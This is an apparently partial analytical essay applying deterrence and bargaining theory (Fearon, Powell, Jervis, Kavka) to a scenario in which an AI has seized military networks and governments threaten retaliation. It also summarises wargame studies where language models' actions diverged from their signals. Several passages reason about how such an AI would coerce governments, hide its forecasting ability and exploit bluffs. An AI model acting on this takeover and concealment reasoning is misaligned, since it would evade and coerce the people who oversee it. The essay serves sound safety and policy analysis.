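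How often the AI challenges bluffs depends both on how well it recognises them and on how much risk of retaliation it will accept. Suppose again that one government in five would carry out its threat, and that the AI holds back when it puts the chance of retaliation above 10%. It classifies each government as sincere or bluffing, and is right about 65% of the sincere ones and 65% of the bluffers. Out of 100 governments, it classifies 52 of the 80 bluffers and 7 of the 20 sincere ones as bluffing. About 12% of these 59 governments are sincere, which is above the AI's 10% limit, so it holds back even against them and every bluff works.

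The AI begins to act on its classifications once about 69% of them are right. At 75%, it classifies 60 bluffers and 5 sincere governments as bluffing, and it challenges all 65 because the chance of retaliation has fallen to about 8%. The 5 sincere governments retaliate. An AI that could not read governments at all would have challenged none of them, so a moderate ability to read them has caused fighting in 5% of cases. The AI accepts this because it gains 10 from each of the 60 bluffers and loses 90 to each of the 5 sincere governments, a net gain of 150.

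At 90% accuracy, bluffers lose more than they gain on average, so some irresolute governments stop making threats. If they all stopped, the AI would know that every remaining threat was sincere and would challenge none of them, and bluffing would become worthwhile again. The two sides are in balance when bluffs are as common as sincere threats. Of the governments that the AI classifies as bluffing, 10% are then sincere, and the AI does equally well by challenging or holding back. If it challenges eight out of nine of them, a bluffer's chance of being challenged is 90% × 8/9 = 80%, and an irresolute government does equally well by bluffing or making no threat. In this balance, one irresolute government in four still bluffs. To stop bluffing completely, the AI would have to catch more than 80% of bluffers without ever mistaking a sincere government for one.

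### Dividing a pie with an AI

So far the AI could only challenge or hold back. If it can also adjust how much it takes, we can ask who benefits when it can read resolve. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why governments ever fight when war harms both sides. In his example, two sides are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. Each expects $30 from war, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

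One of his answers is that each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. A government that would not fight has every reason to say that it would. If certain words made the opponent take less, every government would use them, so the opponent would learn nothing from them.

Fearon gives July 1914 as an example of this problem. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight. Three days earlier, their foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Russian warning sounded just like a bluff, but a forecaster who could read Russian resolve would have known it was sincere.

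Suppose an AI and a state are dividing 100 units of something both want, such as computing power. In a war, each has an even chance of getting everything. The AI and a resolved state would each lose 10 by fighting, while an irresolute state would lose 30 because it cares more about the harm. A side's reservation value is the least it will accept rather than fight, which is 50 − 10 = 40 for the AI and a resolved state, and 50 − 30 = 20 for an irresolute state.

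The AI makes one final demand, and the state accepts it or fights. Fearon's model works similarly, except that one side simply takes what it wants and the other decides whether to go to war over it. An irresolute state will give up as much as 80, but a resolved state will give up only 60. An AI that can't tell them apart can safely demand 60 from everyone, or it can demand 80 and end up at war with the resolved states. If w is the share of states that are irresolute, the larger demand earns it

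80w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 40w,

which is more than 60 when w is above one half.

If 60% of states are irresolute, an AI that can't read resolve demands 80 from every state and fights the 40% that are resolved, earning 64 on average. An AI that can read resolve demands 80 from the irresolute states and 60 from the resolved ones, and never fights. If only 40% are irresolute, an AI that can't read resolve demands 60 from every state and never fights, while one that can read it takes 80 from the irresolute states.

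| Share of irresolute states | Can the AI read them? | Chance of war | States' average | AI's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40% | 28 | 64 |
| 60% | Yes | 0% | 28 | 72 |
| 40% | No | 0% | 40 | 60 |
| 40% | Yes | 0% | 32 | 68 |

When most states are irresolute, the AI's ability to read resolve prevents every war and makes no state worse off. Each war would have destroyed 20, so avoiding war in 40% of cases saves 8 on average, and the AI keeps all of it. Resolved states gain nothing because the AI's final demand leaves them with what they expected from fighting. They would benefit if the two sides split the savings evenly, since each resolved state would then get 50 instead of 40.

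When most states are resolved, there are no wars to prevent. Irresolute states get 40 if the AI can't distinguish them from resolved ones, and 20 if it can. Reading resolve can prevent wars, but it also removes what irresolute states gain from being mistaken for resolved ones. The size of each effect depends on how common irresolute states are.

Making war more costly for the AI can protect irresolute states, but only if the AI can't read their resolve. Fearon shows that when one side doesn't know the other's cost of fighting, its best demand carries some risk of war as long as its own cost is small enough. Suppose that 60% of states are irresolute and that a war would cost the AI 40 instead of 10, so it would expect only 10 from fighting. If it couldn't read resolve, demanding 80 from every state would earn it an average of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 10 = 52, and it would do better to demand 60. An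 AI that could read resolve would still demand 80 from irresolute states, however much a war would cost it, because it would know that they wouldn't fight.

### What silence reveals

An AI might be able to identify irresolute governments without being good at forecasting individuals. If resolved governments can prove their resolve, the AI can draw conclusions about those that offer no proof.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this is disastrous for the weak. The paper is mainly about whether an AI that gives public advice can help a defender without also helping an attacker. In the example, the AI is on the defender's side. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which when it chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The outcome for each side depends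 on that choice and on the defender's strength.

| Attacker's choice | Strong defender gets | Attacker gets against it | Weak defender gets | Attacker gets against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0 | −2 | −10 | 3 |
| Minor attack | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| No attack | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none, so it chooses the minor attack. The defender gets 2 whether it is strong or weak.

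Now suppose the AI knows which kind of defender it is advising and can prove it publicly. If the defender is strong, the AI will say so, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3 instead of 2. The attacker knows this, so it takes silence to mean that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves the weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff across both kinds falls from 2 to −3.5, even though the AI is well informed and acts only in the defender's interest.

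The defender would be better off if the AI could promise in advance never to reveal anything. Such a promise is hard to keep because the AI would have reason to break it whenever the defender turned out to be strong. The promise would have to be binding before the AI learned which kind of defender it was advising.

A government that can prove its resolve faces the same temptation even without an AI adviser. Suppose some of the governments threatening the data centre let outsiders inspect their strike plans and the legal orders authorising them. An AI that could not predict what any particular president would do could still look closely at the governments that refused. This assumes a government can prove its resolve, which is far from certain.

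Silence is also less reliable evidence of weakness when strong governments have other reasons to keep quiet. Fearon notes that governments rarely publish war plans, because an enemy who knew them would do better in the war. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country had about a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence, and a historian Fearon quotes suggests that its army may have concealed its strength. Russian leaders who took Japan's silence for weakness would have been wrong.

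This kind of secrecy can protect weak defenders. Suppose that half of the strong defenders in the example by Mattsson and colleagues stay silent because proof would expose their plans. A silent defender then has a one-in-three chance of being strong. The attacker expects about 1.33 from a major attack and 1.67 from a minor one, so it chooses the minor attack, and a weak defender gets 2 instead of −10. Weak defenders are safe from a major attack as long as at least a third of the strong ones stay silent. Ordinary military secrecy might therefore protect irresolute governments better than bluffing, although it would not help them against an AI that could read their resolve directly.

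A government that gets its own forecaster can also end up worse off. In another example from the same paper, a defender can guess which of two equally likely situations it is in or decline to guess. It loses 10 if it guesses wrong, so without help it declines. The attacker expects this and chooses a move that gives the defender 3. If an AI privately tells the defender the right answer, guessing becomes the better choice whatever the attacker does. The attacker can't see the advice but knows the defender has it, so it switches to its other move and the defender gets only 2.

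### Governments would still be unable to read the AI

Wars disappear in the bargaining example because the state's resolve is the only unknown. The state could instead be the one making the final demand, without knowing whether the AI's losses from war would be 10 or 30. If 60% of such AIs had the higher losses, a resolved state would demand 80 and fight 40% of the time, however well the AI could read the state.

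Goldstein gives several reasons to expect people to misjudge an AI's strength. Developers measure AI systems with tests, and nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of winning a war. There would be no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from. An AI's plans emerge from training, so its developers can't look them up. A system that behaves predictably in tests may also do something surprising elsewhere. People used to obedient AI might not take it seriously as an opponent, and might treat their own victory as certain.

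Overconfidence can prevent a deal even when the AI knows about it. Suppose a resolved state believes it has an 80% chance of winning, while the AI correctly puts the odds at 50%. The state expects 80 − 10 = 70 from war and the AI expects 50 − 10 = 40, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. The AI would know that the state would refuse any offer the AI was willing to make. It could try to correct the state's estimate, but a weaker AI would also claim to be strong, and proving its strength might mean revealing its weapons and its plans for using them.

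### The AI may bluff about what it knows

Irresolute governments decide whether to bluff based on how likely they think the AI is to detect the bluff. With V = 80 and H = 20, an AI that challenged half of all bluffs would gain by convincing governments that it challenged 90% of them, because irresolute governments would then stop making threats. Governments couldn't learn the true rate by asking the AI, because it would claim to be an excellent forecaster whether or not it was.

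The AI could offer evidence that it can read resolve, for example by giving governments sealed forecasts of their minor decisions to open afterwards. Governments make many such decisions, so the AI could establish a record quickly. But success at predicting budget votes would be weak evidence that it could predict a decision to bomb a data centre. Seeing accurate forecasts would also prompt governments to protect their minutes and change their procedures. An AI that could read resolve might therefore prefer to hide this ability and let governments go on bluffing.

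These claims would matter less in the bargaining example. An irresolute state gives in to a demand for 80 whether or not it thinks the AI has read its resolve, because giving in leaves it with 20, which is all it expects from fighting. A resolved state refuses in either case. The AI benefits from boasting about its forecasts because this discourages threats, but boasting has no effect on a government already choosing between accepting a final demand and going to war.

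Goldstein also expects both sides to bluff about their chances of victory. He thinks these bluffs may have unusually large effects because so little is known about what AI systems could do in a war. An AI that could read resolve might detect a government's exaggerations, but the government would have no comparable way to check the AI's claims.

### Wars that information does not prevent

Fearon's other main explanation for war is that governments may be unable to commit to a deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that many accounts of war give this too little attention because they start from models in which fully informed states never fight. In those models, a state always prefers satisfying its opponent to fighting, however much it must concede.

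Powell thinks this is an odd account of how Britain came to fight Germany in 1939. British leaders were uncertain about Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made a series of concessions. As they learned more, they became surer that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's ambitions in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Better information made war more likely because Britain learned that it faced an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy.

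Powell traces many such wars to large, rapid shifts in power. Suppose the AI and a resolved state have 100 to divide every year for ten years. A war gives the winner everything from then on but destroys a fifth of it, so at even odds each side expects 40 a year from fighting, as in the earlier example. Both sides know that after the first year the AI's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 90%.

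If the state fights at once, it expects 400 over the ten years. If it waits, it can get at most the whole 100 in the first year. From the second year on, the AI can expect 90% of 80, or 72 a year, by fighting. It won't settle for less, so the state gets at most 28 a year. The state's total from waiting is then at most 100 + 9 × 28 = 352, so it attacks immediately. Both would be better off if the AI took 55 every year and left the state 45, but the state has no reason to believe the AI would keep to this once it could get 72.

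According to Powell's general condition, this kind of breakdown happens when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. Here the AI's expected return from war rises by 32 a year, from 40 to 72, while peace saves only 20, so the two sides would fight even if each could read the other perfectly.

Goldstein argues that such shifts are likely with AI because he expects its capabilities to jump suddenly. More data and computing power tend to make AI systems more capable, and those systems may speed up the development of their successors. Abrupt changes are more dangerous than gradual ones because two sides facing a gradual change can keep adjusting their bargain. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to try to prevent such a sudden shift.

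A rising power could try to reassure its opponent by limiting its own future strength. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why rising states don't do this more often, and points out that some have accepted demilitarised zones or given up weapons programmes to avoid a war. The AI could similarly agree to limit its computing power. Goldstein recommends capping improvements in AI capabilities, but doubts that the two sides could easily compromise over an AI's right to improve itself, since allowing a little improvement also allows a small shift in power. Governments would also have to verify that the AI was keeping to the limit, which is hard with a system they can't read.

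Skill at prediction could even make such a war start sooner. Goldstein notes that a rising power may expect a preventive attack and strike first. An AI that predicts governments' decisions better than they can might foresee the attack before any cabinet had decided to order it.

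## Showing resolve to an opponent that already knows it

Governments that mean their threats usually work hard to prove it, by moving aircraft, calling up reservists and making speeches that would be embarrassing to take back. Much of this effort is wasted on an AI that can already read their resolve. Some of it still makes the threat more credible, because it changes what a government will want to do if the AI challenges it.

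### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished between signals and indices. A signal is a statement or gesture, such as an ambassador's warning, that has meaning only because both sides understand it the same way. Signals are as easy for a bluffing government to send as for a sincere one. An index is evidence that observers believe because they think the other side could not easily have manipulated it. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile of Jervis, describes indices as hard to fake, either because faking them would take too many resources or because they are too much a part of the actor.

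A minister's announcement that the air force is ready to bomb the data centre is a signal, while the number of bombers that took off within an hour at the last surprise drill is an index. An AI that predicts leaders better than they predict themselves would presumably rely mostly on indices, including some that no human observer would think to use. It might even treat the minister's announcement as an index, if the wording unintentionally revealed something.

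A government can fake an index once it knows which one its opponent trusts. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy landing craft and false radio traffic to simulate an army preparing to invade near Calais, and German commanders kept strong forces there for weeks after the real landings. Deceiving the AI in this way would be harder, because the governments would not know which of its many sources to falsify. Yarhi-Milo argues that human observers' personal biases and their organisations' interests influence which indicators they find credible, so a country's leaders and its intelligence agencies may judge the same adversary differently. An AI might rely on entirely different indicators, and governments are less familiar with AI observers than with human ones.

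Between human governments, words alone can be informative. Robert Trager points out in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat often risks a breach in the whole relationship, beyond the issue in dispute. A government that cares little about the issue has reason to avoid that risk, so the threat is some evidence of resolve. This would probably not help much against an AI that has already seized military networks, because even an irresolute government would have little of the relationship left to lose by making a threat.

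### Costs already paid and costs still to come

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways for leaders to make threats more convincing than words alone. Sinking costs means paying in advance for a measure, such as mobilising troops, that costs the same whether or not the leader later carries out the threat. Tying hands means making the consequences of backing down worse for the leader. The usual example is an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers for making a public threat and then backing down. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating signalling from commitment, which earlier writers had often confused. A predictor makes signalling unnecessary, but a government that would otherwise back down still needs commitment.

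Suppose the AI might seize something that a government values at 20, and that retaliating would recover it but lose the government 30. The government would back down, because it would rather lose 20 than 30. A more resolved government, which values the same thing at 40, would retaliate. Now suppose an opponent can't tell the two apart and challenges any government that hasn't proved its resolve. Avoiding a challenge is worth 20 to the irresolute government and 30 to the resolved one. A military exercise that costs 25 therefore proves resolve, because only the resolved government would hold one.

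The AI already knows which government is resolved and will leave it alone anyway, so that government can cancel the exercise and save 25. If the irresolute government holds the exercise, the AI still correctly predicts that it will back down. The 25 is gone whether or not the government retaliates, so spending it makes neither choice more attractive.

Suppose the irresolute government instead publicly pledges to retaliate, and its leader would lose 15 by breaking the pledge. Backing down would then mean a loss of 20 + 15 = 35, while retaliating would still mean a loss of 30. The government would now retaliate, and an AI that predicts this holds back.

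| What the irresolute government does beforehand | Cost of backing down | Cost of retaliating | Its choice if challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 30 | Backs down |
| Holds an exercise costing 25 | 45 | 55 | Backs down |
| Makes a pledge with an audience cost of 15 | 35 | 30 | Retaliates |

Let v be the value of what the government would lose, k the cost of retaliating, s the sunk cost and a the audience cost. The government retaliates if

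v + s + a > k + s.

The sunk cost s appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves v + a > k. A forecaster that perfectly predicts the government's choice can ignore s but must account for a.

The AI might go ahead despite the pledge, perhaps because it wants the prize more than the government realised. The government would then lose 30 by retaliating, when without the pledge it would have lost only 20. Fearon's model has the same trade-off, since leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but run a greater risk of war.

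Sunk costs can still make a threat more credible, for two reasons. The first is that people do not always ignore money they have already spent. In a 1985 experiment, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer sold theatre season tickets at full price to some buyers and at a discount to others, and those who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season. If a cabinet reacted the same way to an expensive mobilisation, the expense would make it more likely to fight, and a good forecaster would allow for that.

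The other is that the AI may be uncertain. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that a particular government would retaliate. The government then holds an exercise that every resolved government would hold, but that only one in four irresolute governments would. The AI's estimate rises to about 17%, which is above the 10% threshold from the original example, so it holds back. If the AI had started at 0.1%, the exercise would have raised its estimate only to about 0.4%. A resolved government would therefore find it very hard to correct an AI that was wrongly confident it would not retaliate.

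Many military preparations use up money but also put a government in a better position to fight. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising troops costs the same whatever happens next, but also improves the odds of winning a war. Suppose the irresolute government spends 25 on moving bombers closer to the data centre, which reduces the cost of retaliating from 30 to 15. It would now retaliate, since 15 is less than 20. The AI would disregard the 25 already spent but take the bombers' new position into account. Slantchev thinks scholars did not consider mobilisation a useful signal because they looked only at its cost.

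### Four games about restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) give formal versions of this argument, but for promises of restraint rather than threats. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to threaten their survival. If it can't, a rival might start a war to keep the United States from gaining that advantage.

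In their games, state A is either restrained or aggressive, and state B doesn't know which. A first chooses a signal of size m. B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose c. If B stays at peace, A gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. If A exploits it, B loses more than c, while A gains V if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. If A holds back, both sides get zero.

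The games differ only in when A has to pay m. Patell and Guest take the four kinds of signal from the political scientist Kai Quek. His example of an instalment cost is the upkeep of a nuclear base in a country that a state has promised to defend. His example of a reducible cost is building bomb shelters, because the state recovers some of the money through lower losses if it later goes to war. The equivalent for a promise of restraint is a deposit that A gets back if it keeps the promise.

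| Signal | Does A pay if B attacks? | Does A pay if it exploits its advantage? | Does A pay if it holds back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | No | Yes | No |
| Sunk cost | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instalment cost | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reducible cost | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose that c is 20 and V is 50. If A ties its hands with a penalty of 60, even an aggressive A would lose 10 by exploiting its advantage, so it holds back and B can safely stay at peace. Both kinds of A send the same signal in this equilibrium, so B learns nothing about which kind it faces. The signal reassures B only by changing what A will do. A refundable deposit of 60 has the same effect. In both games, the size of the penalty or deposit, m, must be at least V. With a penalty of 40, an aggressive A would still gain 10, so it would exploit its advantage.

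Sunk and instalment costs fail because A bears them whether it exploits its advantage or holds back. They also can't reveal whether A is restrained or aggressive. A restrained A would accept a cost of up to 20 to avoid a war, but an aggressive A would accept up to 70, because avoiding the war also lets it gain 50 later. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive A would therefore also deter the restrained one.

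In the earlier threat example, the exercise could prove resolve to an ordinary opponent because the resolved government had more to gain from it than the irresolute one. It failed only against an opponent that already knew whether the government was resolved. By contrast, sunk costs fail in the restraint games even without a predictor. If B could read A's type perfectly, it would attack an aggressive A that had only spent money, but would have no reason to attack one that had tied its hands with a penalty of 60.

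Patell and Guest also consider what happens if A changes after sending the signal. Suppose there is a chance q that a restrained A becomes aggressive enough to exploit its advantage despite the signal, and that B would lose 100 if it did. B then stays at peace only if its expected loss, 100q, is no more than 20, so q can't exceed 20%. Pledges to retaliate have a similar weakness. The president who made one might leave office before the AI acts, and a successor might lose very little by breaking a predecessor's pledge.

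A shift in power is another difficulty. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial beside what a state could gain from powerful AI, so Patell and Guest doubt that audience costs alone could make restraint credible. A threat may need a much smaller penalty than a promise of restraint, because the audience cost only has to cover the difference between the cost of retaliating and the value of what is at stake, which is 10 in the earlier example. But if the AI became strong enough to raise the cost of retaliating from 30 to 40, the difference would grow to 20, and a pledge with an audience cost of 15 would no longer be enough. Automating the launch would bind the government more tightly than any pledge, but the government would have to give up control.

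### Would voters punish a broken threat?

The audience cost of 15 was an assumption, and the AI would make its own estimate. If voters would forget the pledge within a month and the audience cost were only 5, backing down would cost 25 and the government would back down. A less perceptive opponent might still believe the pledge. The AI has to predict how the leader will expect voters to react, because a leader who wrongly fears their anger will still retaliate.

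A pledge can deter even if the government might not carry it out, because the AI holds back whenever the chance of retaliation is above 10%. If nobody can know in advance how voters will react, and the audience cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20, there is a 50% chance that it will exceed 10 and make the government retaliate, which is enough to deter the AI.

In 2007, Michael Tomz published the best-known experiments on audience costs. He asked American adults to read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some read that the US president had stayed out, while others read that the president had threatened to use force and then stayed out. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher among those who read about the broken threat. When Tomz asked people for their reasons, many said that empty threats damaged their country's reputation.

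Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger later showed that this comparison combines two reactions. Some people dislike the president's inconsistency, while others dislike that the president made a threat at all. The distinction matters to a predictor because a leader whom voters punish for threatening is punished whether or not retaliation follows, which makes that punishment a sunk cost. Only the punishment for inconsistency ties the leader's hands, since the leader can avoid it by retaliating.

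Leaders can also reduce the punishment for backing down. In a 2012 study, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that Americans judged a president less harshly for backing down if the president said that new information had changed the decision. Erik Lin-Greenberg found in 2019 that leaders could limit the damage by substituting another measure for the one they had threatened. A government that had threatened to bomb the data centre could announce new intelligence about civilians inside and impose a blockade instead, and an AI that can predict the decision might also predict that the government would use this excuse.

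In *The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in real crises. They argued that leaders rarely make threats clear enough to trap themselves, because they want to keep their options open. They also argued that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier speech, and that voters may want to defend the nation's honour even when the leader has threatened nothing. Authoritarian opponents also don't seem to reason about democratic voters as the theory expects.

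Historical cases may make audience costs look smaller than they are, however. Kenneth Schultz pointed out in 2001 that leaders who expect a heavy punishment will avoid breaking their threats, so the broken threats that historians can study tend to be those for which leaders expected little punishment. Experiments avoid this problem, but they measure how people react to a short written scenario about a fictional president. Some newer work examines promises. Patell and Guest cite Takei, who concluded from a 2025 survey experiment that audience costs can help make assurances credible.

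None of these studies measures how heavily a cabinet would weigh a loss of approval against casualties. A drop of 16 points might end one presidency and hardly affect another. It seems that public pledges bind leaders somewhat, and that they work best when retaliating would be almost worth it without them.

### Reputation for resolve

Governments also worry that backing down once will invite further challenges. On the day Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, he told his advisers he should have said a month earlier that he didn't care about missiles there. But he had said the United States would not allow them, so he thought doing nothing would increase the danger. His warning came too late to prevent the deployment, which Soviet leaders had approved that spring, but it made backing down riskier.

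Scholars disagree about whether backing down makes opponents see a state as weak, as leaders fear. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer argued that people attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they like to circumstances. An adversary that stands firm can therefore earn a reputation for resolve, but one that backs down rarely earns a reputation for weakness, because its opponent thinks circumstances forced it to.

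Daryl Press went further in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), arguing that leaders in a crisis judge threats by the power and interests at stake at the time. Between 1958 and 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the Western powers over Berlin and let them pass. Press found that American and British officials took his threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew, whereas they should have found them less convincing if past behaviour determined credibility.

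In a 2015 statistical study of many disputes, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that countries that had backed down in the past were more likely to face challenges later. Reputation helps to determine which countries are challenged in the first place, and they argued that Mercer and Press had missed this by looking at crises already under way. Past behaviour can also shape what opponents believe about a country's interests, so opponents who judge a threat by the interests at stake may still be relying on reputation.

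This dispute is about what human leaders infer from the past. For an AI predictor, the question is whether governments that backed down before are more likely to back down again. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results are indirect evidence that they are, if challengers choose their targets sensibly. Even if past retreats don't predict future ones, an AI still has to take into account whether a leader believes in reputation, because a leader who does may fight to protect it.

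This reason to fight may be weaker against an AI that already knows a government's resolve. Suppose that by backing down, the government would lose 20 directly and another 12 from future challenges, because the AI would now think it weak. It would lose only 30 by retaliating, so it would retaliate rather than lose 32. But if the AI already knows exactly what the government values, it learns nothing from seeing the government back down. The government would then lose only 20 by backing down, so it would prefer to do that, and the AI can predict this too. The government would then fight for its reputation only if others were watching, such as rival states or other AI systems that forecast less well.

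### Payne's simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models respond to threats and broken promises in simulated nuclear crises. He had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

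On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then declared its intentions in a signal and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Both sides moved at once, and each saw the other's signal and action only on the following turn. The models could therefore compare an opponent's signals with its actions over the previous five turns, and they remembered major deceptions for longer.

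Payne counted 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27%, and maintained or increased its aggression after the other 208. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude made 34. GPT-5.2's threats succeeded 27% of the time and Claude's 29%, even though Payne found that Claude backed its threats with action more consistently.

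Payne's 27% counts only cases in which the opponent de-escalated, so it isn't the rate at which deterrence worked. A threat to strike if the other side advances any further succeeds when that side stays where it is, but Payne would count it as a failure. His measure is closer to compellence, which is harder to achieve than deterrence. Payne also doesn't say how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so the effect of the threats is unknown.

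The models did pay attention when opponents did less than they had said they would. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals about 75% of the time, but when they differed, it more often did less than it had announced. In its private notes, Claude described GPT-5.2 as one of the "systematic bluffers" and concluded that it had lost its credibility. In games without a deadline, other models escalated against GPT-5.2 and beat it every time. They rated it fairly credible overall, but they had come to expect it to hold back.

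In one game with a deadline, the same inference was disastrous. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's actions had not matched its words and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, and a random accident built into the game turned it into all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had declared the campaign in its signal for that turn, but Gemini could not see the signal before choosing its own move. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with deadlines. Its record of restraint was accurate, but the deadline had changed what it stood to lose by holding back, much as a pledge changes what a government loses by backing down.

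Claude misled its opponents differently. When little was at stake, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. In the middle of the range, where it turned to nuclear threats and displays, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this in their records but did not adapt. In its notes, GPT-5.2 attributed the behavior to poor self-control and did not consider that it might be deliberate. These models therefore predicted far less well than the predictor in the opening case, and their mistakes show only how current systems can misread a record of threats.

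Nuclear threats did not reliably make opponents retreat either. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of all nuclear-level actions, a category that includes warnings. They de-escalated less often after actual nuclear use, though the paper gives the rate as 18% in one place and 14% in another. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), Payne's own summary for general readers, gives 25% as the rate for actual use.

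The study is a preprint with only 21 games, and newer models have overtaken the three it tested. Models played both sides, so it doesn't test whether an AI could tell which human threats are sincere. The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory in proportion to the gap in aggression, and in some scenarios the leaders were told they would lose their allies if they backed down. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which is not very surprising given these incentives.

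In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got different results. Their AI players also led two nuclear powers, in a border dispute, but set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they could not tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explained the difference from Payne's games. An AI that has seized military networks in pursuit of a goal would most resemble the player that was given an explicit objective, so its response to threats may depend heavily on how much it would lose by giving up that goal.

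## Intending to retaliate when retaliation would no longer help

A pledge can make a government retaliate by making it worse to back down, but retaliation may do more harm than any leader would suffer from breaking a pledge. Suppose the AI seizes a network that a government values at 20. Bombing the data centre won't bring the network back, and the AI's drones will respond by doing another 80 of damage. Before the seizure, the threat might have saved the government 20. Afterwards, carrying it out would only raise the total loss from 20 to 100. The officials will see this when they have to decide whether to retaliate, and an AI that predicts them well will know that before it seizes the network.

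### Kavka's paradoxes

Philosophers took up this problem because of nuclear weapons. A country that has already lost its cities can kill millions of people on the other side, but that will not save anyone at home. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Gregory Kavka (1978) described a "special deterrent situation" with four features. To prevent a terrible and unjust attack, the defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people. That intention would very likely prevent the attack. Retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less. If the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

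Kavka expected few real cases in which deterrence requires a sincere intention to retaliate, because a bluff is usually enough. He allowed for exceptions, such as when the defender is a group that bluffs badly because it decides collectively, or when the attacker is shrewd and knows the defender well. Both exceptions would apply when several governments threaten an AI that can predict their actions, so the cases Kavka thought rare would become normal.

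Kavka's first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. He assumes that when enormous harm is at stake, people should do whatever is likely to prevent most of it, as long as this involves at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Forming the intention to retaliate will very likely prevent the attack, so there is little risk that the defender will have to act on it. The defender should therefore form the intention, although retaliating would be wrong. Most people believe that intending to do wrong is itself wrong, and Kavka thinks this is because an intention usually matters only through the act it leads to. A deterrent intention matters through its effect on the potential attacker, and if it succeeds, the act never happens.

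The second paradox is that a rational and good person cannot form the intention to retaliate if attacked. A good person treats conclusive moral reasons as settling what to do, and a rational person's intentions follow that person's own view of the reasons. The defender knows in advance that after an attack the reasons against retaliating would be conclusive. Vowing to retaliate would only be an attempt to form the intention. A vengeful person, who wants to punish attackers regardless of how it affects others, can form it.

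Kavka derives a third from these two, that it can be right for a good person to become worse. The defender can't become vengeful just by deciding to, and has to start some process, such as a re-education programme, that will change what he or she values. Kavka compares this to a lazy student who enrols at a good college in the hope of picking up the other students' habits. The defender could also hand the decision to someone known to be eager to punish, or to a machine.

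These are moral arguments, but the second also applies to a government that cares only about its own losses. Such a government has a reason not to retaliate because retaliating raises its loss from 20 to 100.

### The toxin puzzle

Five years later, Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) presented the same difficulty in a case with no enemy and no moral question. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks for the intention, and if you have it, the money is in your account by ten in the morning. You may then change your mind and keep the money.

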